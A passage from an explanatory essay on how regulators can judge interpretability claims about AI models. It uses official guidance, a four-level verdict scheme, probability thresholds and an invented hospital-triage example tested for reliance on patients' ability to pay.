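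The system still depends on judgement. Guyatt and colleagues describe one review that called a study high-risk if it had a single serious flaw, another that required two and a third that required three. They doubt that anyone will establish the right number, because nobody knows how often such flaws distort results. They also cite studies in which raters using a well-known tool for judging trials often disagreed. Two people should therefore assess the developer's answers separately and then compare their conclusions. The Working Group discourages modified versions of GRADE, so an overseer who borrows its ideas should not call her rating a GRADE rating.

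### What official guidance requires

No official standard from 2025 or 2026 appears to set a test that a finding about a model's internals must pass. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the voluntary code of practice under the AI Act, comes closest. It covers developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, so it would not normally apply to a hospital's triage model. Developers who sign it promise evaluations with internal validity (the study supports its conclusion), external validity (the conclusion holds outside the study) and reproducibility (others can repeat the work).

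They also promise evaluators suitable access, which can include the model's activations, and enough time, typically at least 20 business days. Independent evaluators must test the model too, unless it is no riskier than one already judged safe or the developer has searched and found nobody qualified. The appendix that sets these requirements doesn't explain what would make a probe or a circuit valid. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collects good practices for the same three goals, but its specific advice is for benchmark tests and studies of how much AI helps people do something.

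American guidance has also concentrated on other kinds of testing. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until March 2026 on a draft guide to testing what models do, and acknowledged that consistent practices are "only beginning to emerge". NIST's *Outline* for a broader testing standard put specific methods in an appendix, partly because some are immature. In August 2026 NIST published TEVV-Athlon, a framework for assessing an AI system's real-world effects. Lan and colleagues reviewed the AI Act and American rules on credit and medical devices, and found that these rules require transparency without specifying how to achieve it.

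*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, gives financial regulators more detailed advice. It lists five weaknesses of current explanation methods. Explanations can be inaccurate, change drastically after small changes to the input, fail to hold for other data, or mislead people by sounding plausible, and there is no accepted measure of whether they are correct or complete. The paper suggests that regulators demand more for riskier uses and ask for several methods instead of one. Where explanations fall short, banks could add safeguards such as human oversight and an automatic cut-off.

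### Four possible verdicts

Without a standard to apply, an overseer needs her own way to turn the developer's answers into a verdict on the claim.

| Verdict | When it applies | What the overseer does with the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | The claim is too vague to test, no result could have refuted it, or it failed a control or a rerun | Gives it no weight, though it may still be true |
| Treat as a lead | The claim is clear and passed its controls, but nobody has measured the method's error rate on comparable models | Uses it to decide what to test next |
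| Accept as support | The method also did well in a blind test on comparable models, outsiders repeated the analysis, the log is complete, and behavioural tests agree | Counts it towards approval, together with the behavioural tests |
| Rely on it alone | More than one team has met all the other requirements for internal evidence, using models that acquired the property naturally, and even the upper bound on the miss rate is low enough for the stakes | Can approve the model even if behavioural tests cannot settle the question |

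No published method seems to meet the conditions in the last row for an absence claim about a large model.

How low the miss rate has to be depends on the harm that a mistake would do. Let p be the probability that the triage model uses ability to pay. Let H be the harm of approving a model that does, and D the harm of refusing one that doesn't. Approval is the better choice when p × H is less than (1 − p) × D, or in other words when:

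p < D / (D + H)

If a wrongful approval is 3 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, p must be below 25%. If it is 19 times as bad, p must be below 5%, and if it is 99 times as bad, below 1%. Suppose the regulator starts with p at 30% and the method wrongly flags 10% of clean models. To bring p below 5% using the method alone, the developer would have to test it on at least 26 models that use ability to pay, without missing any. To bring p below 1%, the developer would need at least 140 such models, again without missing any.

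The regulator usually only needs to decide whether a wrongful approval would be about 3, 20 or 100 times as bad, so she doesn't need exact values for H and D. An interpretability researcher can't make this decision for her, because it depends on the law and on what delays do to patients.

### Deciding the triage claim

All the developer's answers, test results and estimates in this example are invented, apart from the findings of two named studies.

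Before she reads the analysis, the regulator estimates a 30% chance that the model uses ability to pay in some way. She considers wrongly approving the model for unrestricted use about 19 times as bad as wrongly refusing it, so she wants that probability below 5% before she approves it. Then she sends her seven questions.

The developer originally wrote that its analysis found "no sign of insurance status". It now claims that version 3.2 does not use ability to pay, whether the record states it or the model infers it. Staff agreed in advance to withdraw the claim if altering the pattern their probe identifies as "uninsured" changed the average score by more than half a point. The score changed by 0.2 points, the same as when they altered random patterns. In a blind test, the method caught all 20 models that used insurance status and wrongly flagged 2 of the 20 that did not. An outside laboratory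 repeated the analysis on another hospital's records and reached the same conclusion before seeing the developer's. The log lists all 34 probes staff trained, including 9 they dropped.

The answer about the test models is the weak one. Staff had trained all 20 to read the insurance entry, and none to infer ability to pay from an address or a referring clinic. The blind test is therefore evidence that the model doesn't read the entry, but it doesn't show whether the model infers ability to pay from other information.

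The regulator can check whether the insurance entry affects a patient's place in the night's order without looking inside the model. She asks the hospital to take 2,000 real records from past nights, change only the insurance entry in each, and see whether that place changes. She compares places because they determine who waits longer.

The hospital also needs to make an irrelevant change for comparison. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) changed one detail at a time in cases given to triage models. In one model, describing the patient as uninsured changed the urgency level in 5.7% of cases, and describing the patient as an English speaker changed it in 6.3%. Some of these shifts may reflect sensitivity to any edit rather than bias. Describing the patient as commercially insured changed the level in 8.5% of cases in the same model,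 mostly towards lower urgency, and in 19.9% of cases in another model.

In the hospital's test, changing "insured" to "uninsured" moves 31 patients down the order and 29 up. Changing how the patient prefers to be contacted moves 30 down and 32 up, so the insurance entry seems to make no difference. If it had moved 200 patients down and 10 up, the regulator would have rejected the developer's claim, however good the internal analysis looked.

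This test can't detect inference from other entries, because those entries are the same in both versions of the record. *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) shows that such inference occurs. All three models in the study acted on a patient's socioeconomic status when the case stated it. One of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash, also did so in all six pairs of cases where the only clue to that status was a ZIP code.

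The hospital therefore repeats its test with addresses, employers and referring clinics, and again finds no more movement than after an irrelevant change. But the model might still respond to a combination of clues. The regulator's statistician advises her to assume that these tests would miss a quarter of models that infer ability to pay, and wrongly flag a tenth of those that don't. To be cautious, she applies her whole 30% to inference. Of 1,000 such models, 300 would infer ability to pay, and the tests would clear 75 of those and 630 of the other 700. The probability that the hospital's model infers ability to pay is therefore 75/705, or about 11%.

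She accepts the internal analysis as support for the claim about the insurance entry, though the behavioural test had already provided most of the evidence. She treats the claim about inference as a lead to investigate. Since 11% is too high for unrestricted use, she approves a six-month trial at one hospital. Nurses there will set the order themselves and use the score only as a second opinion, and the hospital will repeat its tests every month. Under these conditions, she considers a wrongful approval only about 3 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, so she can accept a probability of up to 25% that approval is wrong.

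A better answer about the test models would have changed her decision. If the developer had also tried its method on 20 models that infer ability to pay, and had caught them all, the upper bound on the miss rate would be 13.9%. At that rate, the method would miss about 10 of the 75 models that the behavioural tests had wrongly cleared, and it would clear 567 of the 630 clean ones. The probability that a cleared model infers ability to pay would fall to about 2%, low enough for unrestricted approval. This assumes that the internal method and the behavioural tests fail on different models, but even if the method missed twice as many of those 75, the probability would be about 4%. If the method had caught only 12 of the 20, however, the miss rate could be as high as 61%. The probability would then be about 7%, and she would still approve only the trial.

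### Gaming the questions, and asking too much

A developer that knows the seven questions can prepare good answers without doing good work. Staff could plant insurance status so that it is easy to find, or hire a laboratory that always agrees with its clients. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour, and that a study can pass an audit and still have faults it doesn't cover.

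The regulator can make this harder by choosing the records herself and having an independent laboratory make the planted models, without telling the developer how those models learned to use ability to pay. Researchers already have shared tests of this kind. Lan and colleagues recommend InterpBench, a set of 86 partly artificial models with known circuits, and MIB, a benchmark that scores methods on private test data. These could help establish a method's foundational validity, but the developer would still have to show that it works on triage models.

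She also shouldn't add up the answers like exam marks. In the invented heart-attack study, a single bad measurement invalidated the conclusion although everything else was sound. No one has tested whether these seven questions help overseers tell sound claims from flawed ones. They might only make overseers stricter, so the experiment with emergency physicians and a checklist would be worth running.

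Strict demands could also cause a regulator to discard useful early evidence. Many interpretability findings come without a measured error rate, and a small company may be unable to afford 140 planted models. But weak evidence can be a good reason to run a test. Suppose an employee reports that a probe can read insurance status unusually well just before the model produces its score. The hospital can edit the insurance status in copies of its records and check within a few days whether the score changes. The regulator should follow up such a warning, but she should not accept equally weak evidence as reassurance, because she might then skip a test that would have revealed a problem.

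She should also avoid penalising a developer for reporting many failed analyses, or other developers will learn to leave theirs out.

Lan and colleagues want guidelines to set only minimum requirements. Some researchers think the field is too young or changes too quickly for standards, but Lan and colleagues argue that early drafts would show where researchers disagree, and that general approaches such as activation patching will probably outlast particular techniques. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would sometimes let a bank use a model that falls slightly short of the standard for explanations, if it clearly performs better than simpler models and the bank adds safeguards. The triage trial is a similar compromise. The regulator's approval should name the missing evidence, in this case a blind test on models that infer ability to pay, and should expire after six months if the developer hasn't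 supplied it.
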